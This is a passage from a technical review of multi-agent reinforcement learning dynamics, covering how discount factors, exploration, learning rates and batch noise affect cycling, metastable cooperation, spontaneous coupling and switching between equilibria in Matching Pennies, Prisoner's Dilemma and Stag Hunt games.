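Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.9 makes exploration nine times as strong and steps one-ninth the size. Both changes favour convergence, and neither results from learners giving more weight to future rewards. If the rewards were unscaled and β stayed at 5, SARSA learners would need a learning rate below 0.28 to be stable near even choice, whatever the discount factor. Reward scaling therefore seems to account for all of the stabilising effect of a higher discount factor close to the equilibrium.

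The Q-learning and SARSA runs show no chaos because these learners forget. Their equivalent exploration weight is at least 0.22, more than twice the level that removed chaos in Geng and colleagues' study. At that weight, only a large step can destabilize them, and the only combination that cycles has an equivalent step of 3.6. For actor-critic learners, which do not forget, each update near even choice multiplies their distance from it by √[1 + (αβ(1−γ)/2)²]. This factor exceeds 1 at every setting, so they always spiral outward. At α = 0.8 it falls from 2.06 at γ = 0.1 to 1.02 at γ = 0.9, which may be why their exponent tends to fall as γ rises.

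Patience itself seems to cause the chaos that Geng and colleagues found. Reward scaling cannot explain it, because in continuous time and without exploration, multiplying all rewards by 1−γ only makes the learners follow the same path more slowly. Myopic agents learn in each state separately, so each state has only two log-odds values, and two values that evolve smoothly in continuous time cannot be chaotic. Valuing the future connects the two states into a system of four values, which is large enough for chaos to be possible.

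One set of runs by Barfuss and colleagues supports this account. At γ = 0.9, they raised β while keeping αβ constant, which weakens forgetting without changing how strongly the agents respond to rewards. The SARSA learners then behaved increasingly like the chaotic actor-critic learners. A sharper test would be to repeat the patient, fast run (γ = 0.9, α = 0.8) with β = 50 instead of 5, which cancels the effect of scaling. The stability condition predicts that SARSA learners will no longer settle. But the condition describes only small deviations from even choice, so it cannot predict whether they will cycle or become chaotic.

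## Memoryless learners: apparent cooperation and lasting oscillation

When Goll and colleagues ran the ordinary Q-learning algorithm on the Prisoner's Dilemma with memoryless agents, some pairs seemed to cooperate for millions of rounds, and at a high discount factor the pairs ended up oscillating indefinitely. Two such agents should end up mostly defecting, because they cannot reward or punish each other as memory-one learners can, and players in the one-shot game have no reason to keep switching actions in response to each other as they do in Matching Pennies. The infinite-batch model predicts that the agents will mostly defect within a few hundred updates at any discount factor.

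### Estimates that go out of date

Ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action the agent has just taken. If the agent takes action a with probability X(a), its estimate for a therefore moves at an average rate of αX(a) per round. An agent with α = 0.01 and γ = 0 that cooperates 1% of the time takes about 70 rounds to halve the error in its estimate for defecting, but about 6,900 rounds to do the same for cooperating.

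The Boltzmann rule makes this worse, because an agent rarely tries an action with a low estimate and so rarely updates that estimate. At a temperature of 1, an agent tries the action with the lower estimate about once in 150 rounds if the estimates differ by 5, once in 22,000 if they differ by 10, and once in 3.3 million if they differ by 15.

The model that Goll and colleagues propose takes this into account. On average, each estimate changes per round by

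αX(a) [R(a) + γ max_b Q(b) − Q(a)]

where R(a) is the expected reward against the partner's current policy. Earlier averaged models leave out the factor X(a), which is why the future value cancels in them. Once the factor is back, the future value raises the estimate for the more frequent action faster, so γ affects behavior even though the game has only one state. Goll and colleagues trace the omission to the 2003 derivation by Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts, which assumes without stating it that every estimate changes in every round.

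### Two million rounds of cooperation

Goll and colleagues use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 with α = 0.01 and a temperature of 1. In one run at γ = 0.8, one agent began by cooperating 90% of the time and the other 70%, with all estimates close to 0. Both soon cooperated almost always and kept doing so for about two million rounds. Then cooperation collapsed. One agent defected almost always for a period, after which both began to oscillate.

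Out-of-date estimates explain why it took so long. While both agents cooperate, each one's estimate for cooperating rises toward 3/(1−γ), which is 15. Defecting once against such a partner and then cooperating again is worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, so the agents would switch if their estimates were accurate. But if an agent's estimate for defecting is still 3, a gap of 12, it defects only about once in 160,000 rounds. Each defection raises that estimate by 1% of the distance from 3 to 17, or 0.14. At that temperature and learning rate, closing the gap takes roughly 1.2 million rounds. A gap of 13 would take about 3 million.

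The discount factor limits how large the gap can become. At γ = 0, the estimate for cooperating cannot rise above 3, so the agent keeps trying defection and soon discovers its advantage. At γ = 0.97, the estimate can rise to 100. Goll and colleagues report that, at this discount factor, two identical agents that start out cooperating 90% of the time stay cooperative for longer than any computer could feasibly simulate, although their equations show that this cooperation is not an equilibrium.

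During such metastable cooperation, the policies barely change. The only sign that the cooperation may not last is the slow rise in the estimate for defecting, so Goll and colleagues recommend checking all the estimates, not just the behavior they produce.

The starting estimates also matter. If they start at the lowest possible value, as in the run above, every reward raises the estimate for the action just taken and makes the agent more likely to repeat it. If they start at the highest possible value, which is 5/(1−γ) = 25 at γ = 0.8, rewards lower the estimate instead. The estimate for the agent's most-used action falls fastest, so the agent keeps switching and neither estimate goes badly out of date. Goll and colleagues found no metastable cooperation from the high starting estimates. From both starts, the agents eventually reached the equilibrium at γ = 0 and oscillated at γ = 0.8.

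### One turn of the cycle

The oscillation has the same cause as the long cooperation, but now the estimates lag behind a partner whose behavior keeps changing. The table shows each action's true value to an agent if its partner's policy stays fixed.

| Partner cooperates | At γ = 0: cooperate / defect | At γ = 0.8: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of the time | 0 / 1 | 4 / 5 |
| 27% of the time | 0.8 / 2.1 | 9.1 / 10.4 |

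When the partner becomes more cooperative, both actions gain value. The advantage of defecting hardly changes, and it is the same at γ = 0 and γ = 0.8. But both values have to rise by more than 5 at γ = 0.8, compared with about 1 at γ = 0. The estimate for the more frequent action rises first, so the agent greatly overrates that action for a while. A higher discount factor makes this error larger because it increases the part of the value that both actions share.

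Goll and colleagues describe how this plays out at γ = 0.8 for two agents that begin by cooperating 50% and 48% of the time:

1. Both estimates for defecting rise faster than those for cooperating. Agent 2 is slightly ahead and soon defects almost always. Against a constant defector, agent 1's estimates approach 4 and 5, so it cooperates 27% of the time.
2. Agent 2's actions are now worth 9.1 and 10.4. With accurate estimates it would cooperate about 22% of the time, but its estimate for cooperating is far too low and rarely changes. It therefore keeps defecting for a long time.
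3. The low estimate finally catches up, and agent 2 starts to cooperate. Both of agent 1's actions gain value. Since agent 1 mostly defects, its estimate for defecting rises first and it almost stops cooperating.
4. Agent 2 now faces a defector, so both of its actions lose value. Its estimate for defecting falls quickly while its estimate for cooperating lags behind, and it cooperates much more. The agents have swapped roles, and the process starts again.

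Later turns are shorter than the first. In this run, the regular oscillation began after about 70,000 rounds.

### Why the equilibrium loses its stability

The corrected model has the same equilibrium as the earlier ones, because every estimate is accurate at equilibrium and how fast each one changes no longer matters. If the partner cooperates with probability x, defecting earns 1 + x more than cooperating. At a temperature of 1, the equilibrium therefore satisfies x = 1/(1 + exp(1 + x)), which gives x ≈ 0.227 for any discount factor.

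Whether the agents return to this point after a small disturbance does depend on γ. Goll and colleagues found numerically that the equilibrium loses stability at γ ≈ 0.75. Below that value, the policies spiral back to the equilibrium. Above it, they spiral outward to a closed loop, which they follow indefinitely. Paths that start outside the loop also approach it. Mathematicians call this change a supercritical Neimark-Sacker bifurcation, where "supercritical" means that the loop is stable and starts small, growing as γ rises past the threshold.

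For small learning rates, the threshold also follows from a short formula. Let s = x(1−x)/T, which measures how strongly the probability of cooperating responds to a change in the estimates at temperature T. Linearising the corrected model around the equilibrium shows that a small difference between the two agents dies out if

γ < 1 − 4s + (1 + 3s) × x/(1−x)

The 4 and 3 are what an agent gains from its partner's cooperation when it defects (5 − 1) and when it cooperates (3 − 0). With x = 0.227 and s = 0.175, the right-hand side is 0.75, which agrees with the numerical result. The last factor, x/(1−x), is the ratio between the rates at which the two estimates change, and here it is 0.29. If both estimates changed at the same rate, this ratio would be 1, the condition would become γ < 2 − s, and no discount factor could violate it. The equilibrium is therefore unstable because the estimates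 change at different rates.

A disturbance that affects both agents equally dies out at every discount factor. In the deterministic model at γ = 0.8, two agents with identical estimates therefore still reach the equilibrium, but agents whose estimates differ even slightly, as those of real learners always do, end up in the loop.

The learning rate doesn't appear in the condition. As long as it is small, it determines only how long each oscillation takes, about 3,300 rounds near the threshold at α = 0.01 and ten times as long at α = 0.001. Lowering α, the usual remedy for instability, therefore slows the oscillation but doesn't stop it.

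Temperature matters much more. The same formula gives:

| Temperature | Cooperation at equilibrium | Equilibrium unstable above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | γ = 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 10% | γ = 0.45 |
| 1 | 23% | γ = 0.75 |
| 2 | 34% | never |

Above a temperature of about 1.4, the agents use both actions often enough to keep their estimates up to date. At very low temperatures, they hardly respond to small changes in their estimates near equilibrium, so again they must be more patient to oscillate.

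These thresholds apply to unscaled rewards. If the agents multiplied their rewards by 1−γ, as in Barfuss and colleagues' model, and kept a temperature of 1, the equilibrium would be stable at every discount factor. This is the same reward-scaling effect as in Matching Pennies. With unscaled rewards, the agents explore equally at equilibrium for every γ, so the instability comes from the larger future values that their estimates have to track, not from a change in exploration.

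### Learners with a fixed error rate

An ε-greedy agent with two actions takes the one with the lower estimated value with probability ε/2, however large the gap between the estimates. This prevents million-round delays at ordinary exploration rates, but the two estimates still change at very different speeds. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows that this difference in speed can sustain cooperation indefinitely.

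In their game, two players each have two dollars and decide whether to put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. At g = 1.8, each player gets 3.6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3.8 and a lone cooperator 1.8. Up to a constant, this is a donation game with b = g and c = 2 − g.

Banchio and Mantegazza simulated Q-learners in this game with γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. The agents learned to defect when g was low. At higher values they mostly cooperated, with occasional short lapses.

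Suppose both agents currently prefer to cooperate. Occasionally one defects by accident and earns 3.8 instead of 3.6, so its estimate for defecting slowly overtakes its estimate for cooperating, and it starts to defect regularly. Its partner now gets 1.8 for cooperating and soon defects as well. Both then earn 2, and their estimates for defecting fall quickly because they defect in 95% of rounds. They rarely cooperate, so their estimates for cooperating stay close to the value of mutual cooperation. Cooperating soon looks better to both, and they return to it at almost the same time. Neither spends long enough cooperating against a defector to learn how little that earns.

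Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. The agents explore independently, but their estimates move together because each agent's reward depends on both agents' actions.

In the limit of very small steps, the cycle shrinks to a point at which the estimates for cooperating and defecting are equal. Whichever action looks better, learning pushes the estimates back toward equality. Geng and colleagues call this point a *pseudo-equilibrium*, because it lies on the boundary where the agents' behavior switches and is not a set of accurate estimates. For agents that start with the same estimates, both papers prove that a stable one exists when

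ε < 1 − √(c/b)

At g = 1.8, the limit is about 0.67, far above commonly used exploration rates. At this limit, an agent updates its preferred action twice as often as the other. With more exploration, it updates the two actions at rates too similar to sustain cooperation, and defection is the only stable outcome.

Geng and colleagues also derive the share of time for which cooperating looks better:

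w = 1/2 + √[(b(1−ε)² − c)/(b − c)] / [2(1−ε)]

The table applies this formula to a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, where the limit on ε is 0.55. The last column includes exploratory moves.

| Exploration rate ε | Cooperating looks better | Agents cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.9% of the time | 99% |
| 0.1 | 98.5% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 93% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 63% |

Neither formula contains γ, because a higher discount factor scales both estimates without changing which one is larger. Moriyama, Kurihara and Numao (2014), in *Cooperation-Eliciting Prisoner’s Dilemma Payoffs for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found cooperation even at γ = 0, where the learners ignore future rewards. With T = 100, P = 1, S = 0, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.25, the share of rounds with mutual cooperation rose from 1% to 73% as R rose from 10 to 99.

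The high learning rate probably contributes to this result. After a long spell of mutual defection at γ = 0, each agent's estimates are 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. If both agents then cooperate by accident, their estimates for cooperating rise to αR. With α = 0.25 and R = 90 this is 22.5, so a single accident makes both agents prefer cooperation. With α = 0.01 it would be only 0.9, which is still below the estimate for defecting.

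The discount factor helps determine which starting estimates lead to cooperation, as it did for memory-one learners in self-play. Geng and colleagues find that, when exploration is rare, agents that initially prefer defection escape it if their estimate for cooperating exceeds the value of permanent mutual defection. That value rises with γ. High starting estimates lead ε-greedy agents to the pseudo-equilibrium but prevent metastable cooperation among Boltzmann agents.

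The proofs assume that both agents start with identical estimates. Banchio and Mantegazza report that the system is chaotic when the starting estimates differ, although in simulations it stays close to the pseudo-equilibrium and the agents cooperate about as often. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses simulations to study players with different exploration rates, which the closed-form results do not cover.

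### Does it count as cooperation?

Banchio and Mantegazza regard spontaneous coupling as a form of collusion. They argue that an observer could not distinguish its outcomes from those of firms that monitor each other imperfectly and punish deviations. Geng and colleagues instead attribute the pseudo-equilibrium to insufficient exploration and biased estimates, and look for mechanisms that make cooperation the more profitable choice.

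Why the agents cooperate makes little difference to the people affected by their behavior. If two pricing programs keep prices high for years, customers pay just as much whether or not the programs have a strategic reason to do so. The cooperation at the pseudo-equilibrium also lasts as long as the algorithm and the game stay the same.

Cooperation between memoryless agents does not show that they have learned to reciprocate. One way to check is to stop one agent from learning while the other continues. A memory-one agent whose partner keeps playing Win-Stay Lose-Shift has a reason to keep cooperating if it is patient enough, but a memoryless agent whose partner's policy is fixed will eventually prefer defecting, because its actions don't affect the partner's behavior.

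Partners can also exploit this kind of cooperation, as Goll and colleagues point out. Suppose the Boltzmann agent has estimates of 15 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, and its partner starts to defect in every round. Each time the agent cooperates, it receives 0 and its estimate for cooperating falls by a fraction α(1−γ), or 0.2%. The estimate takes about 800 rounds to fall from 15 to 3, and for most of that time the partner collects 5 per round instead of 3. At γ = 0.97, the same proportional fall would take more than 5,000 rounds. A higher discount factor therefore makes memoryless agents slower to respond to exploitation, whereas in repeated games with memory it gives agents a reason to avoid provoking punishment.

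### Updating every action at the same rate

If uneven updating causes the false cooperation and the oscillation, making the updates even should remove both. *Frequency-adjusted Q-learning* evens out the updates by taking larger steps for actions chosen less often. Goll and colleagues report that Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls defined it as a separate algorithm in 2010, after noticing that ordinary Q-learning did not follow the averaged equations. Kaisers and Tuyls changed the algorithm to fit the model and argued that the new version behaved better.

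The agent multiplies its usual step by κ/X(a), capped at 1, where κ is a constant below 1. Every action with probability X(a) of at least κ then has the same average learning rate, X(a) × ακ/X(a) = ακ. In the game above, any κ below 0.227 equalises the two rates near the equilibrium, which is then stable at every discount factor.

The limit on the step size prevents a single rare reward from overwriting an estimate, but it also leaves the correction incomplete. With κ = 0.1, the estimate for an action that the agent takes 1% of the time still updates at only a tenth of the rate of those for common actions. The adjustment also slows learning overall, since even the estimates for common actions update at an average rate of ακ.

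Large batches have a similar effect on ε-greedy agents. At ε = 0.1, an agent takes its less-favoured action at least once in 96% of batches of 64 rounds, so both estimates change in almost every update. The pseudo-equilibrium, derived for updates after every round, probably disappears with batches of this size.

Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that an agent learns its dominant action if it updates all its actions at equal rates. This holds in any game where every player has a dominant action, whatever learning algorithms the others use, as long as all the players keep exploring. An agent can achieve equal rates by also updating the actions it did not take, using the rewards they would have brought. A TD learner normally doesn't know those rewards, but a market's designer could supply some of this information.

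Goll and colleagues describe such changes as treating the symptoms, because each agent still faces a partner that keeps changing. They also list ε-greedy exploration as a possible remedy. It prevents the probability of choosing an action from falling almost to zero, but Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations show that ε-greedy learners can also cycle between cooperation and defection.

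## How the learning rate turns chance into switches between outcomes

In the averaged equations, learners that reach a stable equilibrium never leave it, but real learners can, because they base each update on a limited number of rounds and a run of luck can change which of two estimates is higher. How often a pair with a constant learning rate α switches between cooperation and defection depends on α and on the batch size B, the number of rounds an agent averages over before it updates.

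### Why the estimates never settle

Suppose two ε-greedy agents with ε = 0.1 play a Stag Hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1. Both currently prefer to defect, so each cooperates by chance in 5% of rounds. Cooperating earns 4 if the partner also cooperates and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.2. Defecting averages 1.05. The partner may have cooperated in two of an agent's last ten attempts at cooperation, or in none, so the agent's estimate of the value of cooperating fluctuates even though neither policy has changed.

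With a constant α, the estimate is a weighted average of past rewards. The latest reward has weight α, the one before it α(1−α), and so on. Old rewards fade while new ones keep arriving, so the estimate never stops moving. If a single reward has standard deviation σ and each update averages m rewards for the action, the standard deviation of the estimate is

σ √[α / ((2−α) m)]

In the example, σ is 0.87 and a batch of 64 rounds contains about three cooperative moves. With γ = 0, the estimate for cooperating varies as follows.

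| Learning rate α | One reward per update | Batches of 64 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

When the learning rate α is small, the noise depends only on its ratio to the batch size, α/B, so doubling α adds as much noise as halving the batch. Raising the discount factor γ also adds noise. Meylahn and Schäfer point out that the variance of Q-learning estimates grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ).

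### Cooperation with and without noise

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, found that noise can promote cooperation. They studied two memory-one learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 1, P = 0, and either T = 1.5 and S = −0.2 or T = 1.25 and S = −0.25. The agents were ε-greedy and used Expected SARSA, a variant of SARSA whose target averages over the actions the agent might take next.

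To separate the effects of the parameters, they first worked out which policies are stable, which depends on the discount factor γ and the exploration rate ε. Always Defect is again stable everywhere, while Win-Stay Lose-Shift requires

γ > [2(T−1) + ε(1−S−T)] / [2(1−ε)²]

In the first game, the threshold is 0.5 with almost no exploration, 0.60 at ε = 0.1 and 0.93 at ε = 0.3.

They then added the learning rate without the noise by running the infinite-batch equations from 250 random starting tables at γ = 0.99. At most 40–50% of the starts led to Win-Stay Lose-Shift, and only when α and ε were both below about 0.1. When agents with perfect information use α = 1, each jumps straight to the best reply to its partner's previous policy, and at most 4 of the 256 possible pairs of policies lead to Win-Stay Lose-Shift. A smaller learning rate therefore helps cooperation even without noise.

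Finally, they used finite batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, with α = 0.3 and ε = 0.1. The share of pairs playing Win-Stay Lose-Shift rose steadily to more than 80%, about twice the best result without noise. Without noise, most starting points at this learning rate lead to permanent defection. The shares of Always Defect and Grim Trigger first rose and then fell, which suggests that many pairs settled on these policies and later left them.

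Barfuss and Meylahn repeated the simulations with batches of 1,000 to 10,000 rounds and with learning and exploration rates up to 0.3, running 1,000 pairs per setting. After two million rounds, almost all pairs played Win-Stay Lose-Shift in a large proportion of the settings. Three patterns stood out:

- At ε = 0.3 there was little cooperation, although Win-Stay Lose-Shift is still stable there at γ = 0.99.
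- At ε = 0.03 the pairs took longer to cooperate than at intermediate exploration rates.
- A higher α made them cooperate sooner but sometimes lowered the final level.

Batch size had no consistent effect across the whole range, but learning in batches was faster. Agents using batches of 2,048 reached the high levels of cooperation in on the order of 100,000 rounds, or about 50 updates, while agents that updated after every round took about a million rounds.

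Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that noise favours Win-Stay Lose-Shift because it is harder to dislodge than the other two policies. They offer simulations that fit this idea, but no theory of how often pairs switch.

### Switching rates in the Stag Hunt

Geng and colleagues provide such a theory for a simpler game, in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*. They add a noise term to the averaged equations:

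dQ = μ dt + √Σ dW

Q is the list of all the agents' estimates, t counts batch updates, and μ is the average update from the deterministic limit. W is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, and Σ is the covariance of a single update. If an agent chooses an action in a fraction π of a batch's rounds, the variance of that action's update is approximately α²v/(Bπ), where v is the variance of the TD error, so rarely chosen actions have the noisiest updates.

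In the Stag Hunt, only the gap z = Q(C) − Q(D) affects behaviour. If almost every batch contains both actions, the future value cancels out of z, as it does in the infinite-batch model, so the discount factor has no effect. z then fluctuates around the true difference in reward, and the pair switches outcome when z crosses zero.

For the defecting pair above, the true difference is 0.2 − 1.05 = −0.85. With B = 64 and α = 0.1, z has a standard deviation of 0.11, so zero is 7.8 standard deviations away. The chance that a normally distributed quantity strays k standard deviations from its mean falls roughly as exp(−k²/2), which is exp(−30) here. At α = 0.2, the distance is 5.5 standard deviations and the chance is roughly exp(−15).

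When exploration is rare, the two switching rates simplify to

rate of leaving defection ≈ exp[−B(P−S)² / (α(R−S)²)]

rate of leaving cooperation ≈ exp[−B(R−T)² / (α(T−P)²)]

Each numerator contains the gap that luck must overcome, and each denominator contains the range of rewards for the rarely chosen action. For R = 4, S = 0, T = 2, P = 1 and B = 64, the exponents are:

| | Leaving defection | Leaving cooperation |
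|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1, rare exploration | −40 | −2,560 |
| α = 0.2, rare exploration | −20 | −1,280 |
| α = 0.1, ε = 0.1 | −30 | −1,252 |
| α = 0.2, ε = 0.1 | −15 | −626 |

Doubling the learning rate halves every exponent. Under rare exploration, this makes escape from defection almost 500 million (exp(20)) times as likely. Leaving cooperation is so rare that no one would ever observe it. An agent that defects against a cooperator earns only 2, so luck cannot make defection look better than mutual cooperation, which earns 4. For the agent to leave cooperation, its partner would have to defect by accident in about half of all rounds for long enough to lower the agent's estimate for cooperating.

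The formulas depend on several conditions:

- For the simplified versions, ε must be small, yet Bε must be large enough that both actions appear in almost every batch. With B = 64, it is hard to satisfy both.
- B/α must be large, so that switches are rare.
- Each agent must draw its batch independently from a large store of experience collected under the current policies.
- The learner must play against a copy of itself, so that both players switch at the same moment.

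Even then, the formulas give only the dominant exponential factor. They also treat batch averages as normally distributed, which poorly describes a reward that is usually 0 and occasionally 4. At ε = 0.1, the agent cooperates exactly once, and its partner cooperates in the same round, in about 0.6% of batches. At α = 0.1, three such batches in a row are enough to end defection. This has a probability of about one in 4 million, whereas exp(−30) is less than one in 10 trillion. At α = 0.2, two in a row are enough, and the probability is one in 25,000. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the learning rate's effect correctly but greatly underestimates how often these agents escape defection.

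In simulations by Geng and colleagues, pairs that began in defection moved to cooperation sooner when batches were smaller. In the public goods game, agents in two groups cooperated sooner than agents in eight. The proposed reason is that the agents in two groups collected fewer samples per batch.

The time learners take to leave an outcome grows exponentially with the batch size B only if the outcome is stable. In *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*, learners start near an unstable equilibrium, and the time they take to leave grows only with the logarithm of B, because noise only has to start a movement that the game then amplifies.

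### Faster escape or more time in the better outcome

A higher α makes a pair more likely to escape defection, but also more likely to fall back into it. The share of time the pair spends in each outcome depends on the ratio of the escape rate to the return rate. In the theory of Geng and colleagues, the logarithm of this ratio is proportional to B/α, so lowering α increases the share of whichever outcome is harder to leave.

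With rare exploration, that outcome is mutual cooperation whenever cooperation is risk-dominant. It can also be mutual cooperation when defection is risk-dominant, because the amount of noise differs between the two outcomes. In the Stag Hunt from the first section, where hare always pays 3, hunting hare is risk-dominant, but at ε = 0.1 the formulas still give stag as the outcome. The noise differs because a pair that hunts hare occasionally earns 4 by trying stag, while trying hare never earns a pair that hunts stag more than 3.

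A game with less extreme exponents shows both effects of α. Suppose pairs leave defection at a rate of exp(−0.8/α) per update and leave cooperation at a rate of exp(−1/α). The last three columns show the average share of time that pairs spend cooperating when all pairs start in defection.

| α | Average wait in defection | Average wait in cooperation | First 10,000 updates | First million updates | Long run |
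|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.9 million updates | 485 million | under 0.1% | 5% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 3,000 | 22,000 | 65% | 88% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 55 | 148 | 73% | 73% | 73% |

The best learning rate is 0.2 over 10,000 updates, 0.1 over a million and 0.05 in the long run. So fast learners can find cooperation sooner in runs that are short compared with the time it takes to leave defection, while slow learners cooperate more in runs that are long compared with the time it takes to leave either outcome. If defection were the harder outcome to leave, a lower α would instead increase the long-run share of defection, though slow learners that happened to start out cooperating could still look cooperative for a very long time.

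An observer can easily misjudge these waits from a single run. For a related model, *Metastability in Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* (2018) shows that the times between switches are approximately exponentially distributed, so the chance of a switch hardly depends on how long the pair has gone without switching. A pair that doesn't switch in a million updates could still have an average wait of only 330,000 updates, since about 5% of waits last at least three times the average.

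### How long a simulation has to run

Meylahn and Schäfer tested whether their simulations were long enough. They ran memory-one Q-learners for 200 million rounds from ten starting tables, and accepted a setting only if the share of time spent in each of the main policy pairs differed by less than five percentage points between starts. Settings with both a low learning rate (α) and a low exploration rate (ε) failed. The exploration rate needed to pass was roughly proportional to γ/α, where γ is the discount factor, so halving the learning rate roughly doubled the exploration rate needed. They therefore used only learning and exploration rates of at least 0.1 in their main simulations.

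Within that range, they predict which outcome takes up most of the time from the size of the gaps between estimates. A pair is most likely to leave an equilibrium in the situation where its best and second-best actions are closest in value. Meylahn and Schäfer calculate this smallest gap for Win-Stay Lose-Shift and for Always Defect, and expect the policy with the larger one to prevail. When exploration is rare, Win-Stay Lose-Shift prevails if

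γ > (T − R + P − S)/(R − P)

The condition for Win-Stay Lose-Shift to be stable, rather than to prevail, is the same but without the P − S term. In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, the strategy is stable above γ = 0.25 but prevails only above 0.5, or above 0.63 at ε = 0.1. Between the two thresholds, agents can learn to cooperate but will spend most of their time defecting.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the rule on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and parameters. They scored it with macro F1, on which 1 is perfect and a rule that always gives the same answer gets at most 0.5. The rule predicted well whether mutual defection would fill at least half of all rounds, scoring about 0.95, but it scored only 0.6 to 0.7 for mutual cooperation. Near and above the boundary, only one agent cooperates in many of the rounds.

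The rule may also explain why Barfuss and Meylahn found little cooperation at ε = 0.3, since its full version puts the threshold above 1 in both of their games. But it also puts the threshold above 1 in one of the games at ε = 0.2, where they report high cooperation. The algorithms differ, and the rule does not account for differences in the amount of noise, which mattered in the Stag Hunt.

Meylahn and Schäfer's threshold doesn't contain α, and in the Stag Hunt theory α affects how strongly an outcome is favoured but not which one. For memoryless learners that hardly explore, α can also affect which outcome is favoured. *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) shows that, in the limit where such learners stop experimenting, a relation between the learning rate and the payoffs determines whether they cooperate or defect. A likely reason is that when accidents are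 extremely rare, the outcome depends on how many of them it takes to reverse a preference. In the one-shot game from the previous section, a single joint accident was enough at α = 0.25 but not at α = 0.01.

*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) applies the same kind of analysis to pricing algorithms and distinguishes the long-run outcome from collusion that lasts only in the short run.

### Letting the learning rate fall

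A decaying learning rate removes the noise. With α = 1/n at the nth update, the estimate is the plain average of everything the agent has seen, so its fluctuations shrink to zero. The usual conditions for single-agent convergence are that the learning rates add up to infinity, so that the agent can correct any starting error, and that their squares have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. Barfuss and Meylahn stress that this benefit is specific to single agents, for which better information can only improve decisions. When several agents learn together, noise can get them out of a bad outcome.

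The switching formulas suggest how a decaying learning rate stops the switching. In the example above, the chance of leaving defection at update n becomes exp(−0.8n) if α = 1/n. A pair that still defects at the tenth update has less than a 0.1% chance of ever leaving. More generally, exp(−0.8/α) shrinks faster than α² as α falls, so any schedule whose squared learning rates have a finite sum allows only a finite number of switches on average. The learners therefore settle on an outcome that depends on their starting estimates and early luck.

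A much slower schedule avoids this problem. If α = 0.8/ln n, the chance of leaving defection at update n is 1/n, and the chance of leaving cooperation is 1/n^1.25. Summed over all updates, the first is infinite and the second is finite, so in this approximation every pair eventually leaves defection and eventually stops leaving cooperation. Simulated annealing, a search method that lowers a temperature slowly enough to escape from poor solutions, uses the same principle, and *Metastability in Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* draws the comparison. But this schedule takes a long time, since α would still be 0.058 after a million updates. The squares of these learning rates also have an infinite sum, which violates the standard conditions for single-agent convergence.

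If the number of updates is limited, a designer could lower α in steps. In the example, 1,000 updates at α = 0.2 bring 73% of pairs into cooperation, and another 100,000 at α = 0.1 raise this to 88%. Lowering α to 0.05 then keeps the share almost unchanged for the next million updates. If the pairs had used 0.05 from the start, only about one in ten would have left defection by then.

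## When agents, or good and bad news, have different learning rates

In most of the models so far, both players have used the same single learning rate. Letting rates differ, within or between agents, is another way to deal with a partner that keeps changing. Some designs with unequal rates make learners settle, while others help them find a better outcome.

### Estimates that change faster than behavior

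The simplest change is inside a single agent. Leslie and Collins (2002), in *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games*, give each agent a critic that learns faster than its actor. After every round, the agent does three things:

1. It moves its estimate for the action it took a fraction μ of the way toward the reward.
2. It works out the Boltzmann probabilities that its estimates imply.
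3. It moves its policy a fraction λ of the way toward those probabilities.

An ordinary Boltzmann Q-learner moves its policy the whole way in step 3. Here both fractions shrink over time, but λ shrinks faster, so λ/μ goes to zero. Eventually the estimates are nearly correct before the policies move, as in Geng and colleagues' actor-critic model.

Leslie and Collins prove that such agents converge in two-player zero-sum games and in partnership games, where any number of players all receive the same reward. They converge to a point where every agent plays its Boltzmann response to the others, which is close to a Nash equilibrium if the temperature is low. Even in a partnership game, that equilibrium may not be the best one.

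Accurate estimates can reduce cooperation. Goll and colleagues' memoryless Q-learners cooperate for millions of rounds only because some of their estimates are out of date. If their critic updated these estimates fast enough, they would settle at the equilibrium and cooperate 23% of the time.

In games with several states, γ affects how slow the actor has to be, because the critic learns more slowly when γ is high. At α = 0.01, each update reduces the critic's remaining error by a fraction of about 0.006 when γ = 0.4, but only 0.0001 when γ = 0.99. An actor with a learning rate of 0.0001 is therefore slow compared with the critic at γ = 0.4, but not at γ = 0.99.

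### One player slower than the other

A fast critic does not always make learning settle. In three-player Matching Pennies, player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. If all three change their policies at the same speed and the temperature is below 0.25, choosing both actions with equal probability is unstable and the players can cycle.

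Leslie and Collins therefore also give the players different learning rates, and for any two players, the ratio of the slower one's rate to the faster one's goes to zero. Suppose player 1 is the slowest and player 3 the fastest, the temperature is 0.2, and player 1 currently plays heads 60% of the time.

1. Player 3 adapts to player 1 and plays heads 27% of the time.
2. Player 2 adapts to player 3 and plays heads 9% of the time.
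3. Player 1's best response is now to play heads only 2% of the time, so its probability slowly falls from 60%.

As player 1's probability falls, the other players readjust. They reach 50% when player 1 does, and then no player has a reason to change. The system settles because only player 1's probability moves independently, and a single quantity moving smoothly along a line cannot cycle.

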